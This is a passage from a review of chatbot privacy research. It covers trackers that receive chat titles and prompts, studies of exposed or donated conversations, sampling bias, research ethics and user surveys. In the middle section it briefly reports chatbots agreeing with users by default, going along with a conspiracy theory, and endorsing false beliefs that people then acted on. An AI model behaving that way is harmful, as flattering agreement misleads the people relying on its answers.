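Bekos and colleagues tested 42 sites in May 2026 and found that 21 sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent users' exact prompts.

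Most of these sites probably didn't intend to send conversations to advertisers. A tracker that reports page titles reveals little in an online shop, where a title might be "Winter boots". The same tracker might send "Panic attacks after divorce" from a chatbot site, because the title there is often a summary of the conversation.

The report that the browser sends might look like this invented example:

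```
https://tracker.example/collect
  ?page=https://chat.example/c/7f3a91
  &title=Panic+attacks+after+divorce
  &visitor=48213
```

The visitor number alone doesn't identify anybody. But if the tracker was also running when the user signed up, it may have read the email address from the registration form and sent it with the same number. The tracking company can then connect the two reports and learn who is having the panic attacks. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that sent titles or prompts to trackers, 11 also sent the user's email address.

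Some sites send a hashed email address, a scrambled version produced by a fixed formula. This offers less protection than it seems to, because an advertising company that already has the address can apply the same formula and look for a match.

The sample included 17 sites for health, legal or educational questions. The researchers described symptoms of anxiety and asked about medication on the health sites, and asked about immigration status on the legal sites. Eight of the 17 sent titles to trackers, assuming that every general-purpose site that sent a prompt also sent a title. That is about the same proportion as among the general-purpose chatbots, although users of the specialized sites are more likely to be asking about something sensitive.

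### A second study of the same chatbots

In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) had already tested 20 popular chatbots with the prompt "pregnancy test near me". They found that 17 shared some information with at least one outside company. The data varied widely, and some of it revealed nothing about what the user asked. Fifteen chatbots sent the conversation's web address or identifying code, neither of which normally contains any of the text.

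The most revealing data went to Microsoft Clarity, a "session replay" service that records a visit for the site's staff to watch later. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent Clarity the exact prompt and readable parts of the answer. ChatOn's answer, for example, listed pharmacies that sell pregnancy tests. Microsoft's Copilot also used Clarity, but the researchers saw no readable conversation text in what it sent. A chatbot company can apparently study how people use its site without recording what they write.

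The studies differ in how long they watched the browser:

| | Jazlan and colleagues | Bekos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots tested | 20 | 42 |
| Test | One prompt, recorded until the answer finished | Account creation, two chats and switching between them |
| Sent titles or words from the prompt to outside companies | 4 | 21 sent titles |
| Sent exact prompts | 3, to a session replay service | 9 |

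The second study may have found larger numbers because its sessions were longer, so the increase doesn't show that tracking grew worse. A chatbot often titles a chat only after answering the first message, and the tracker may not report the title until the user does something else, such as opening another chat. Jazlan and colleagues stopped recording when the answer was complete, so they could have missed titles sent later. Bekos and colleagues designed their longer sessions with this delay in mind.

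The two results also cannot be added together, because all but one of the 20 chatbots in the earlier study were among the 42 in the later one. The exception was OpenRouter's own chat site, which was left out because the later study excluded routers. The overlap is a useful check, because two teams working separately found trackers receiving conversation data on many of the same sites. Bekos and colleagues also cite a smaller study of four prominent platforms, which used recordings of browser traffic and found trackers and some leakage.

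Jazlan and colleagues repeated the test in private mode on the chatbots that had one, and saw substantially less tracking. Most of the 20 services didn't have such a mode, and where one exists, people must know to switch it on before they type.

### Is this a leak?

A chatbot company could reasonably object that sending a chat's title to an analytics firm isn't a leak in the ordinary sense. The company installed the tracker itself and uses the analytics firm as a supplier, much as it uses a hosted backend to store the chats. No stranger has found the title through a search engine. Shops and news sites run the same trackers, and few people would say that a shop has leaked the title of its page about winter boots.

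The objection is strongest for conversation addresses. An analytics firm that receives one learns that somebody opened a certain chat but usually can't read it. On sites where the address opens without a login, however, the tracker receives something close to a share link.

It works much less well for exact prompts. A hosted backend needs the text of a chat to store it, and an inference provider needs the text to answer it, but an analytics firm can count visits without knowing that the visitor is looking for a pregnancy test.

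Genspark shows that the reason for sharing a prompt matters more than the prompt's wording. The site sent the whole prompt to Google Maps to display a map. This is at least understandable, because the user had asked for something nearby and a map needs a search term. Genspark also sent the same prompt to Clarity, which had no part in answering the question.

Some chat titles reveal more than others. "Weather in Boston" hardly matters, but a title made from a health question can reveal as much as the prompt, especially with an email address attached. It seems fair to call that an exposure, since the user had no reason to expect an advertising company to receive the title. It is still much narrower than the exposure at Codeway, where anyone could have read the chats in an open database. Here the data reaches particular companies, which may have agreed to limits on its use.

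The browser recordings show what left the user's computer, but not whether an employee at the tracking company looked at it or whether the company used it to choose ads. Class-action complaints against OpenAI and Perplexity allege similar transmissions.

Chatbot companies could prevent much of this without giving up analytics. If a site titled every conversation page "Chat" and showed the summary only in the list of past chats, trackers that read page titles wouldn't capture sensitive information from them. Session replay would need a separate fix because it records the contents of the page.

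### What the tests could miss

A canary reveals only that someone has used it, so Dragos would have seen nothing if a reseller had collected thousands of prompts, ignored the passwords and kept the personal stories. The test would also have missed a company that stored prompts to train a model, or a thief who recognized the keys as bait. AWS keys attract people who want money or computing power, but someone looking for blackmail material would have little reason to try one.

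The fact that nobody has used a planted secret therefore doesn't prove that a service is private. Somebody may still use it later, since the link in the Feishu case surfaced after 24 days. The largest theft covered only a few short windows in October, so a tester who sent prompts to the same provider on other days might also have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

Dragos hasn't published a list of providers that passed, and such a list would be easy to misread. Its results also don't give a failure rate for the industry, because three compromised providers would be 30% of ten but 3% of a hundred. Dragos sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the notices from OpenRouter, MiniMax and Together AI support important parts of its account.

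The tracker studies share some of these limits. Both tested websites, not phone apps, which may contain different trackers. Bekos and colleagues worked from the eastern United States and accepted every cookie request, so users who live in other countries or refuse cookies might be tracked less. Jazlan and colleagues used Chrome, which lacked the tracking protection that Safari and Firefox offer.

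Neither team could see what a chatbot company does with a conversation after it reaches the company's servers. Jazlan and colleagues found that ChatGPT sent data with fields used by two analytics services, Datadog and Statsig, to an address on chatgpt.com. They counted this as traffic to the site itself because the browser sent it there. A browser test can't detect whether a company then forwards such data from its servers to a supplier.

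## Content analysis: what exposed conversations show about reliance on chatbots

In November 2025 The Washington Post published an analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations it obtained through the Internet Archive. People talked to the chatbot about their emotions in about 10 percent of them, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Has Problems Saying No*. OpenAI had estimated that emotional use made up under 3 percent of messages.

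Both figures could be right, because the newspaper counted conversations while OpenAI counted messages, and the newspaper saw only chats that people had shared. Most studies of exposed chats have similar problems. News reports about them tend to use "reliance" for several kinds of behavior that need different evidence.

### Three meanings of reliance

In the message about panic attacks since a divorce, the writer discloses a health problem but asks for information more than comfort, and is already thinking of seeing a doctor. The message is therefore poor evidence of blind trust in the chatbot. A reporter could still fairly describe the writer as relying on ChatGPT for help with their mental health.

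Disclosing sensitive facts, seeking emotional support, and acting on advice without checking it are different behaviors. For example, someone who pastes in a tax return to have the sums checked discloses a great deal without wanting emotional support, while someone who looks for comfort every night may never mention a name or a diagnosis.

| Behavior | Evidence in a transcript | What the transcript leaves out |
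|---|---|---|
| Disclosing sensitive facts | The user states something private about a real person | Whether it is true, and sometimes whom it concerns |
| Seeking emotional support | The user asks for comfort, or returns repeatedly with the same distress | Whether they also talk to friends or a therapist, and whether the chat helped |
| Acting on advice without checking it | The user reports having done what the chatbot suggested | What they did after closing the chat, and what they looked up elsewhere |

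Disclosure is the easiest of these to measure because it happens in the text itself.

### How often people disclose private facts

Software can find email addresses and phone numbers by their fixed patterns, but much private information, such as an employer or a rare illness, has no such pattern.

WildChat is a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Its creators removed names and similar details before releasing it. In 2024, Mireshghallah and colleagues ran a commercial detector of personal information over a sample of these chats for a study called *Trust No Bot*. *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mireshghallah's team concluded such detectors were not enough, because many disclosures depended on context.

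Mollaeefar's team therefore used a language model to take context into account. In August 2025 they collected shared ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot conversations from web archives and search engines, and analyzed 100,342 of them. They removed the chatbots' replies and replaced recognizable identifiers with placeholders. They then used the model to look for 44 types of private data in what the users had written.

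It flagged 8,131 conversations, or 8.1 percent. Locations were the most common disclosure, followed by names and other personal details. The team rated about three-quarters of the 9,623 disclosures as low risk and 247 as critical, a level reserved for details such as working passwords, account details and identifiable health records.

The 8.1 percent figure mostly reflects ChatGPT, which supplied 87 percent of the conversations. The rate was 7 percent for ChatGPT, 10 percent for Gemini and 37 percent for Copilot. Copilot's sample was small, and its users may have been doing different work, so the higher rate doesn't establish that people are less careful with Copilot.

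The true rate may be much higher than 8.1 percent. Three privacy experts checked 200 conversations by hand, and the model agreed with the majority of the experts on 77.5 percent of them. The experts found private data in 31 of the 117 conversations that the model had passed as safe. If those 117 were typical of all the chats that the model passed, about 31 percent of the whole collection would contain private data. That assumption is very uncertain, since it depends on how the team picked the 200. The experts also noticed more job titles and employers than the model did, and readers may disagree about how private those are.

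Studies of people's own chat histories give similar figures. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found personal data in 35 percent of participants' conversations, and in more than half of those about mental health. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) found it in 34.5 percent of 1.24 million user messages. The similarity to the 31 percent figure may be partly coincidence, because the second study counted messages rather than conversations and each study used its own list of what is personal.

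The gap is much larger for health information. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found explicit personal health information in 21.31 percent of about 180,000 ChatGPT conversations. Mollaeefar and colleagues found only 327 health disclosures in 100,342 shared chats, or about three per thousand chats.

Different definitions explain part of the gap. The most common kind of health disclosure in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* was an age, gender or occupation given as background, so a 45-year-old asking for a running plan could count as disclosing health information. But even its high-risk disclosures, such as detailed clinical histories, appeared in 3.62 percent of conversations, about eleven times the rate in the shared chats. The model's errors probably don't explain the remaining gap, since it found health information about as often as the experts did in the 200 conversations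 they checked. The most likely explanation is that people are reluctant to share chats about their health.

Mollaeefar and colleagues also found that long conversations were riskier. Among the longest 2 percent, one in five contained private data, and 60 percent of the disclosures in them came in the last quarter of the user's messages. People may relax as a chat goes on, but the researchers point out that the task could equally be responsible. Someone might spend an hour improving a cover letter and add their real name and address only at the end. Long chats also contain more messages in which a disclosure could occur, so a higher rate per conversation doesn't necessarily mean a higher rate per message.

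The review site SafetyDetectives examined a much smaller sample of 1,000 public ChatGPT conversations, according to the title reproduced by Dissent (2025), in *ChatGPT Leaks*. Nearly 60 percent of the flagged conversations were "professional consultations", a category that included legal disputes, conflicts at work and family planning, according to Information Security Buzz. This figure describes only the chats that the reviewers flagged, so it can't show that 60 percent of users treat ChatGPT as a lawyer or therapist, though such figures are often restated that way.

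The word counts in the same article can't be right either. It attributes more than 43 million words to 100 chats, but gives the longest chat as 116,024 words, so 100 chats could total at most about 11.6 million. The examples, which include full resumes and accounts of addiction, are still useful evidence that people typed such things.

A first-person disclosure may not be about the writer. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* gives the example of riddles written as "I", which reveal nothing about the user. People also ask on behalf of a parent or friend. Even an accurate disclosure may not require special trust in the chatbot, because a person who wants a useful answer about a medicine has to name it.

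### How often people seek emotional support

Most shared conversations are not about feelings. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, using share links they found through the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. A language model assigned each user message to one of 24 topics, which the researchers combined into seven groups. On average across the five services, 39.6 percent of requests were for information and 12.4 percent were for technical help. Two of the researchers labeled 100 English messages by hand, and the model matched their agreed labels on 82.

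OpenAI's study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, drew on more than 1.5 million messages that 130,000 people sent between May 2024 and July 2025. Nearly 80 percent of use was for practical guidance, seeking information and writing, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI*. The broad pattern is the same in ShareChat. Neither set of topics shows how common emotional support is, though, because someone who asks for practical guidance on a breakup may also want reassurance.

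Users themselves draw the line between emotional support and other uses in unexpected places. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) surveyed 1,343 users and invited them to share their most recent emotional-support message to a chatbot. Of the 731 messages received, only 267 were about mental wellbeing or relationships. Another 158 concerned productivity or knowledge, 93 concerned physical health, and the rest were mostly filler or refusals. Some participants may have pasted in whatever message was handy. Others may have found help with an overdue essay comforting, but a coder who saw only the essay question would classify it as homework.

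Companion apps are a better place to look for emotional reliance because they exist for that kind of conversation. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. They defined emotional reliance as turning to an AI for support and help managing one's feelings, and did not consider it harmful in itself. They called it overreliance when, for example, it became compulsive or began to replace other relationships.

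Five annotators found at least one behavior relevant to overreliance in 63.2 percent of the histories, but in only 9.8 percent of the users' messages. A headline could accurately use either figure, and readers would get very different impressions. The annotators saw signs of harm in 10.5 percent of the histories, or about 12 people's chats.

The team had first removed 41 of its 155 chat histories, which consisted entirely of role-play. A character's declaration of love is weak evidence of how the user feels, so without this step, a scan of leaked companion chats could badly overcount emotional dependence.

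Even sincere messages are a poor guide to a person's health. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) linked 187,093 conversations to the users' answers on a standard depression questionnaire. It cautioned that predictions based on the users' language may be too weak to justify using private histories for clinical screening. Someone reading a stranger's leaked chats, such as the requests for suicide notes in Codeway's database, has even less evidence because there are no questionnaire answers.

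### Prompts from open llama.cpp servers

The chats in these studies came from people who had shared or donated them. In March 2025 UpGuard found prompts whose writers had probably done neither. The prompts were on servers running llama.cpp, free software that lets people run AI models on their own machines.

A llama.cpp server has an optional debugging page, `/slots`, that shows the prompts the model is processing. The software's documentation strongly advises against enabling it in production. If the operator enables the page, connects the server to the internet and requires no password, anyone who finds the address can read what users type. UpGuard (2025) found about 400 llama.cpp servers online at any one time, and 117 of the addresses it checked exposed their prompts.

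Most of the 117 revealed little about anyone. Fifty displayed the same stock question about the uncertainty principle that people use to test models, and 44 had no prompt. Only a few seemed to be in regular use, and three of those were running long erotic role-plays.

UpGuard read two of those three once a minute for 24 hours and collected 952 different messages. It grouped them by their first 100 characters, which normally contained the instructions for the scene, and counted 108 scenarios. Five involved sexual role-play with fictional children aged 7 to 12.

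This is valuable evidence of what some people do with models that run without a company's safeguards, but very weak evidence of how people rely on chatbots in general. Two servers can't represent millions of users, and UpGuard couldn't tell how many people wrote the 952 messages, so one person could have written a large part of them.

### Acting on advice without checking it

According to Gizmodo, The Washington Post found about 17,500 ChatGPT answers that began with words such as "yes" or "correct", about ten times as many as began by contradicting the user. This measures how agreeable the chatbot was, but a "yes" may be the right answer, and it doesn't show what the user did next. In one chat, a user suggested a link between Google's parent company and a Pixar film, and ChatGPT went along with it, describing a secret plan for world domination. The user may have believed this or taken it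 as a joke.

The user's next message is better evidence of reliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 chatbot answers from ShareChat and WildChat, each paired with the user's reply. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. A language model labeled each of these replies as checking the answer, challenging it or accepting it.

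Users checked or challenged 28.7 percent of the answers. In this study, the other 71.3 percent counted as "accepted", which meant only that the user carried on without a visible objection. Some users may have looked the answer up in another window.

The study also had to leave out any answer that the user didn't reply to. Suppose Ana asks how much of a medicine she can safely take, reads the answer and closes the app. She might then check the leaflet in the box or take the dose, but the transcript would be the same either way. By excluding such answers, the study may well have missed the advice people are most likely to act on.

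Users checked answers much more in some conversations than in others. Biswas and Lin singled out the tenth of longer conversations with the most checking and challenging, in which users questioned more than 70 percent of the answers. This group included 14 percent of the technical conversations and 5.2 percent of the writing conversations. The difference is roughly consistent with people questioning answers when they can see them fail. Code that doesn't run gives users an obvious reason to complain, which a rewritten paragraph seldom does.

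The answers were often difficult to check. Almost a third invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33 percent of the saved answers included a written web address. Some of the missing sources may have appeared on the user's screen but been lost when researchers saved the page.

The best evidence in transcripts that users act on a chatbot's responses comes from those who return to describe what they did. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found people who had adopted false beliefs that a chatbot endorsed and then acted on those beliefs, for instance by filing documents, moving away or ending a relationship. Most still held the beliefs. Others had sent someone close to them messages that the chatbot wrote, and later regretted it because the words weren't their own.

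These cases show that some people act on what a chatbot tells them, with serious results. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the method identified harm only when the user acknowledged it in the same conversation. It would miss people who never noticed the harm or were too embarrassed to return to the conversation.

### How sharing changes the sample

Sharing can distort a percentage, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose people have 10,000 conversations, of which 500, or 5 percent, are emotional, and they share 3 percent of the emotional ones and 1 percent of the others. Of the 110 shared conversations, 15 would be emotional, or about 14 percent.

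| Illustrative figures | All conversations | Share rate | Shared conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 500 | 3% | 15 |
| Other | 9,500 | 1% | 95 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 110 |
| Emotional share | 5% | | 14% |

A researcher who collects all 110 shared conversations and labels every one correctly will report that 14 percent are emotional. Collecting more of them won't help, because the error comes from what people chose to share. In general, if the true share is *p* and people share emotional chats *r* times as often as others, the share that a researcher sees is:

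```
r × p / (r × p + 1 − p)
```

Shared chats can also understate emotional use. If people shared emotional chats only a third as often as other chats, the same 5 percent would appear as 1.7 percent.

By this formula, a true share of 3 percent would appear as the Post's 10 percent if people shared emotional chats about 3.6 times as often as others. But counting conversations instead of messages could produce the same gap without any selection. For example, if 100 conversations each have ten user messages, and only ten of the conversations contain emotional messages, three each, then 10 percent of the conversations and 3 percent of the messages are emotional. The published figures are not enough to determine how much of the gap comes from each cause.

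Some evidence suggests that people are less likely to share chats that disclose health information or contain abusive language. ShareChat has a low rate of health disclosures and less abusive language than WildChat. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9 percent of user messages in ShareChat, compared with 6.05 percent reported for WildChat. Yan and colleagues attribute this difference to self-selection, but WildChat's rate may also be unusually high because it offered free and anonymous use.

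People seem to be most careful when they know strangers will read the chat. In *99% of Publicly Shared AI Chats are Safe, New Study Finds*, Aharon, a psychologist at the security company Knostic, studied 13,455 conversations that users had published through tools such as ShareGPT. About 80 percent were about education or self-development, and fewer than 1 percent broke content rules. Aharon thinks people present themselves as curious and responsible when others may be watching. A person who makes a ChatGPT link for one friend doesn't expect strangers to read it, which may be why Cox found confidential contracts and relationship problems among the ChatGPT chats that Google had indexed.

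Asking for consent introduces its own bias. In *From Chatbots to Confidants*, 67.4 percent of British users agreed to share their message, compared with 38.5 percent of German users. A collection of such messages would therefore overrepresent British users even if people in both countries used chatbots the same way. Nguyen and colleagues' transcripts came from a survey of 303 people, of whom 167 agreed to donate their chats.

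The main sources of conversations each leave out different people:

| How researchers got the chats | Used by | Who or what is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Share links in archives or search engines | Mollaeefar and colleagues, Yan and colleagues, The Washington Post | People who never share, and chats they would be ashamed to share |
| Deliberate publication | Aharon | Nearly anything embarrassing |
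| Open servers | UpGuard | Users of ordinary chatbot services |
| Donated histories | Nguyen and colleagues | People unwilling to hand over their chats |
| The provider's own records | OpenAI | Users of other companies' chatbots |

Three of the studies based on share links drew at least partly on archived ChatGPT pages, so they probably analyzed many of the same conversations. If all three found the same pattern, that agreement would be weaker evidence than if they had used separate data.

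OpenAI's records avoid the bias that comes from studying only shared chats, and they are the best guide to what people use ChatGPT for. But outsiders can't inspect those messages, and OpenAI has an interest in how the public sees emotional use of its product. Donated histories offer a partial check because they include chats the user never meant to share, but they come only from people who agree to take part.

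### May researchers use text that people did not mean to publish?

Yan and colleagues argue that their collection was justified because users created the links voluntarily. The researchers didn't bypass any login, and an ethics board approved the work. Mollaeefar and colleagues also collected public links but were less comfortable with this argument, acknowledging that the 2025 backlash suggested many users hadn't understood what sharing meant. I find their position more convincing, because making a link for a friend is weak evidence of consent to being in a dataset.

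Users of an open server or database have agreed to even less. UpGuard only read what the servers displayed and sent no prompts, which avoided disrupting them but did not address the lack of consent. A stronger defense of the research is that it found sexual role-play about children, and an operator running that is unlikely to volunteer the transcripts.

There is a good case for some of this research. Without it, the public would depend largely on chatbot companies for information about how people use chatbots. Mollaeefar and colleagues argue that their findings can lead to better warnings, which would help people like those whose chats they studied. Asking every user for permission would often be impossible, and trying to trace users from their chats would intrude on their privacy further.

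The main objection to studying exposed chats is that it can make the exposure worse by creating another copy that the user can't delete. Even when users donate their chats, they can't consent for the other people they discuss, such as a former partner.

Researchers have handled these risks differently. Mollaeefar and colleagues ran their model on their own machines, so that no chats went to another company, and people read only the 200 conversations needed to check the results. They published no conversation text, withheld how they found the links and promised to delete the collection after publication. Nguyen and colleagues also used local models, and they lightly paraphrased the excerpts they published even though the participants had consented. Paraphrasing matters because a search for an exact quotation may lead to the original page. Digital Digging's journalists withheld the addresses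 of the archived chats they found, according to a copy of their article in the AI Incident Database, and gave the full technical analysis only to members.

Before releasing their conversations for other researchers to download, Yan and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers and other identifiers, then checked the results with a language model and by hand. The license allows only noncommercial research and forbids attempts to identify anyone. These measures offer real protection, but a license can't stop someone willing to ignore it, and *Trust No Bot* found much private context in WildChat even after its creators had removed identifiers.

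Open release does have scientific benefits. Biswas and Lin could study how users question answers without collecting hundreds of thousands of chats again, and other researchers can check their work against the same text. Nobody will be able to reuse or check Mollaeefar and colleagues' collection once they delete it, so it may remain unclear whether 8 percent or nearer 31 percent of those chats contained private data. That loss seems acceptable when the people who wrote the chats may not know their words were public. For questions that need the full text, researchers can often use WildChat or donated histories, whose users at least agreed to take part.

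## Surveys and interviews: what users believe about privacy

Chat transcripts don't show who users thought might read them. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) put this question to 21 American adults who used general chatbots such as ChatGPT for mental health support at least once a month. Seventeen had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used what they wrote, and 13 had never read a privacy policy. Thirteen worried about employers, insurers or other outsiders seeing their chats, but none of the 21 wanted to stop using the chatbots.

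Those interviews took place in August and September 2024, but the confusion is older. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 ChatGPT users for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Some of them assumed that it worked like a search engine, according to the summary in *Beyond PII* (2025). Someone who believes that has little reason to expect a model to learn from their question and perhaps repeat part of it later.

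### How much people know

Interviews with a few dozen people can't show how common such gaps are. In June 2026, the search company DuckDuckGo questioned 1,944 US adults online for its *Survey* (2026), with quotas for age, gender and region. Of these, 53 percent didn't know, or weren't sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Only 25 percent knew that courts or law enforcement can subpoena chats, and 43 percent knew none of six facts about how companies store, review and disclose chats, for example that employees may read them.

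DuckDuckGo publishes its survey method, but on the same page it promotes its own chatbot service, Duck.ai, as more private than its rivals. The 43 percent includes people who don't use AI; among self-described active users, the figure was about a third. Asking people whether they knew a fact also tells them the fact, and some will say yes to avoid looking ignorant, so real knowledge may be lower than reported.

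According to the page's summary, 43 percent of parents who use AI have told it something they never shared with another person. Further down, the page describes the same 43 percent as having told AI something they never told a doctor, therapist, close friend, parent or child. The second claim is weaker because it leaves out spouses.

People can doubt that their chats are private without knowing the details. *73% Fear Their AI Prompts Going Public* (James Martin, 2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people by Exploding Topics, a site owned by the marketing-software company Semrush. About 72 percent used AI tools at least monthly and answered the privacy questions. Of these, 39 percent assumed their conversations were private, 40 percent suspected that companies might save or review them, and 12 percent thought others might eventually see them.

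Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, found similar doubts among 300 American ChatGPT users. On average, these users disagreed that their conversations would remain private. They rated chats as more sensitive than email, and 82 percent called chats sensitive or highly sensitive. Even so, 47 percent had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35 percent their finances.

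British users, too, are generally suspicious but often don't know the details. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least monthly. About three-quarters had already considered that companies might train on their chats, but only 29 percent knew that they could opt out, and 7 percent had done so. In a survey of 3,270 UK adults, Grosse and Ebert (2025) also found that many people did not know how companies use their data or that they can refuse.

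### Medical confidentiality

Seven of the 21 people Kwesi's team interviewed believed that health privacy laws such as HIPAA covered their chats. HIPAA is an American law that binds certain healthcare providers and the companies that handle data for them, so it doesn't cover most chatbot services. One woman remembered signing confidentiality papers with her therapists. She had never done so with ChatGPT, but assumed "that's on what I click to agree and submit".

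The paper's abstract says that participants mistakenly believed this, which makes it sound like nearly all of them did. A third of a small sample is enough to show that some people with a lot to lose hold this belief, but not how common it is. Some of the remarks are also ambiguous. One man said he would "expect" chatbots to follow the same laws as a counselor because the information was just as sensitive, which could be a belief about what the law is or an opinion about what it should be.

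AARP, an American organization for older people, found that 34 percent of older adults think regulations protect whatever they enter if an AI tool calls itself "HIPAA compliant". This figure comes from a larger group but measures a narrower belief, since someone could trust that label and still know that an ordinary chatbot doesn't carry it.

### Deletion

Malki and colleagues have the best evidence on deletion because they tested people's understanding of a specific control. They built unbranded mock-ups of a chatbot's settings and asked people when each possible result of pressing "Delete all chats" would happen.

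| Expected result | Immediately | Within days | Weeks to years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I lose access to my chats | 90% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| My chat history is permanently deleted | 76% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| The model loses what it learned from my chats | 32% | 11% | 9% | 47% |

The 76 percent who expected immediate, permanent deletion would be wrong about ChatGPT, since OpenAI can take up to 30 days to delete a chat, but they were answering about an imaginary app. The mistake in the last row seems more serious, as 43 percent expected the model to lose within days what it had learned from a deleted chat. Deleting a chat doesn't retrain the model. Similarly, 36 percent thought opting out of training would remove what the model had already learned from them.

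These findings don't quite show that people believe deletion removes every copy. The survey had no questions about copies held by a wrapper app's suppliers, a web archive or a friend who had continued a shared chat. It is a reasonable guess that people who expect a model to forget within days also overlook those copies, but nobody has measured this.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts, found frequent fears that private chats might leak even after users had deleted the conversation or their account. People who post about such fears are probably more worried than most users.

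### Share links

The belief that a share link reaches only its recipient is the least well documented of the three, although it matters most to the cases where chats appeared in Google search results. There seems to be no published study in which people looked at a real share dialog and then said who could read the chat. The evidence is still limited to accounts from the few users whom reporters contacted and OpenAI's decision to withdraw its checkbox.

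The closest survey evidence on whether people published chats by mistake concerns Meta AI's public Discover feed. According to James Martin, 53 percent of AI users, and 74 percent of those over 60, didn't know that prompts could become public there. But many of them may never have opened Meta's app, so the result doesn't show that people who shared chats misread the share screen.

### Why people disclose anyway

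KFF (2026), an American health research organization, polled US adults in February and March 2026. About a third had used a chatbot for health advice, and 65 percent of those users said they wanted quick information, according to Medical Economics (2026). In a separate Gallup survey, about seven in ten recent users said they wanted quick answers or more information, or were curious, according to The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026).

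This is a better explanation of why people open the app than of why they reveal private facts in it. Someone can ask what a blood test measures without uploading their own results, yet 41 percent of the health users in KFF's poll had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes.

Malki's respondents gave a more direct reason, that leaving out details makes the answer worse. One worked hard not to share personal information but found the replies "too generic". Only six people raised this problem, but they did so unprompted, in answer to an open question.

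Cost leads a sizable minority of users to turn to AI for health questions. In KFF's poll, 19 percent of people who used AI for health did so because they couldn't afford care, and about one in five because they had no regular provider, according to DHInsights (2026). Among those with household incomes under $40,000, 32 percent gave cost as a major reason. Gallup surveyed more than 5,500 adults in late 2025 and found that 27 percent of recent users didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14 percent were unable to, HealthDay (2026) reports.

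The proportion was higher among the 21 people Kwesi's team interviewed. About half described professional help as too expensive or otherwise out of reach. Therapy is often harder to get than a doctor's appointment, which may explain the difference, but with so few people it could also be chance. One participant, a transgender woman in a rural area, had no friends nearby and few therapists to choose from, so she would have had nobody else to tell if she had held back from a chatbot.

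Others had given up on privacy. Five of Kwesi's 21 participants thought protecting themselves was pointless; one said, "I can't stop it anyway". A respondent in Malki's survey argued that even people who avoid chatbots are "still hoovered up as a data point". Resignation doesn't always lead to disclosure, however. Some distrustful people in the same survey responded by sharing less.

The chatbot's manner also seems to encourage people to disclose more, but perhaps not because they mistake it for a person. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors, and Needs?*, interviewed 21 American users in the summer of 2025. Most didn't believe that a chatbot could care about them as a human does. They still told it more than they otherwise would have, because it was useful and seemed to understand their situation in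 depth. One of Kwesi's participants felt safer describing her trauma to ChatGPT because it "isn't an actual person" and wouldn't judge her.

Cao's team recruited only people who had already found a chatbot empathetic, so their interviews can't show how much less people would disclose to a colder one. Their paper cites more direct evidence from earlier studies by Lee and colleagues, in which people disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings.

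Habit may add to the effect. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people's use of chatbots over time, and participants found it more acceptable to share intimate information with AI after the study than before. They also became more accepting of seeking advice, care and friendship from chatbots, but this change was smaller.

### Do users accept the trade knowingly?

A simpler explanation consistent with all of this is that users know roughly what they are giving up and think it is worth it. One of Kwesi's participants said that she felt less safe the more she revealed, but that "the benefits outweigh the risks". She and four other participants were willing to share freely because they hoped their chats might help other people. In KFF's poll, 65 percent of the people who had given medical information to AI were worried about its privacy.

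The Exploding Topics survey also appears to support this reading. Only 20 percent of users who suspected that companies might review their chats had repeatedly held back sensitive details, compared with 50 percent of those who assumed their chats were private. James Martin concludes that the suspicious users share more freely. That doesn't follow, because someone who never considers telling a chatbot anything sensitive has nothing to hold back. Holding things back may also make people feel that their conversations are private enough.

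There is also evidence that this trade is not fully informed. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), people used a chatbot with a panel for removing private details from their prompts. Seven participants said the experience made them think harder about privacy. One said it had "opened [their] eyes" to how much they had been sharing.

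On average, participants in a study by Tran and colleagues were unwilling to let a chatbot see their search history, email or device, even when explicitly offered a subscription worth $200 a month in return. The offer was hypothetical and concerned additional data, so the result doesn't show that participants regretted the chats they had already written.

Many users probably accept one privacy risk knowingly and are exposed to others they didn't accept. A person can be content for OpenAI to train its models on a conversation about panic attacks without having agreed to let a stranger read it. In Malki's survey, 74 percent were unconcerned or only slightly concerned about companies using chats to train models, but 63 percent were quite or very concerned about a cyberattack that leaked chat histories, names and email addresses online.

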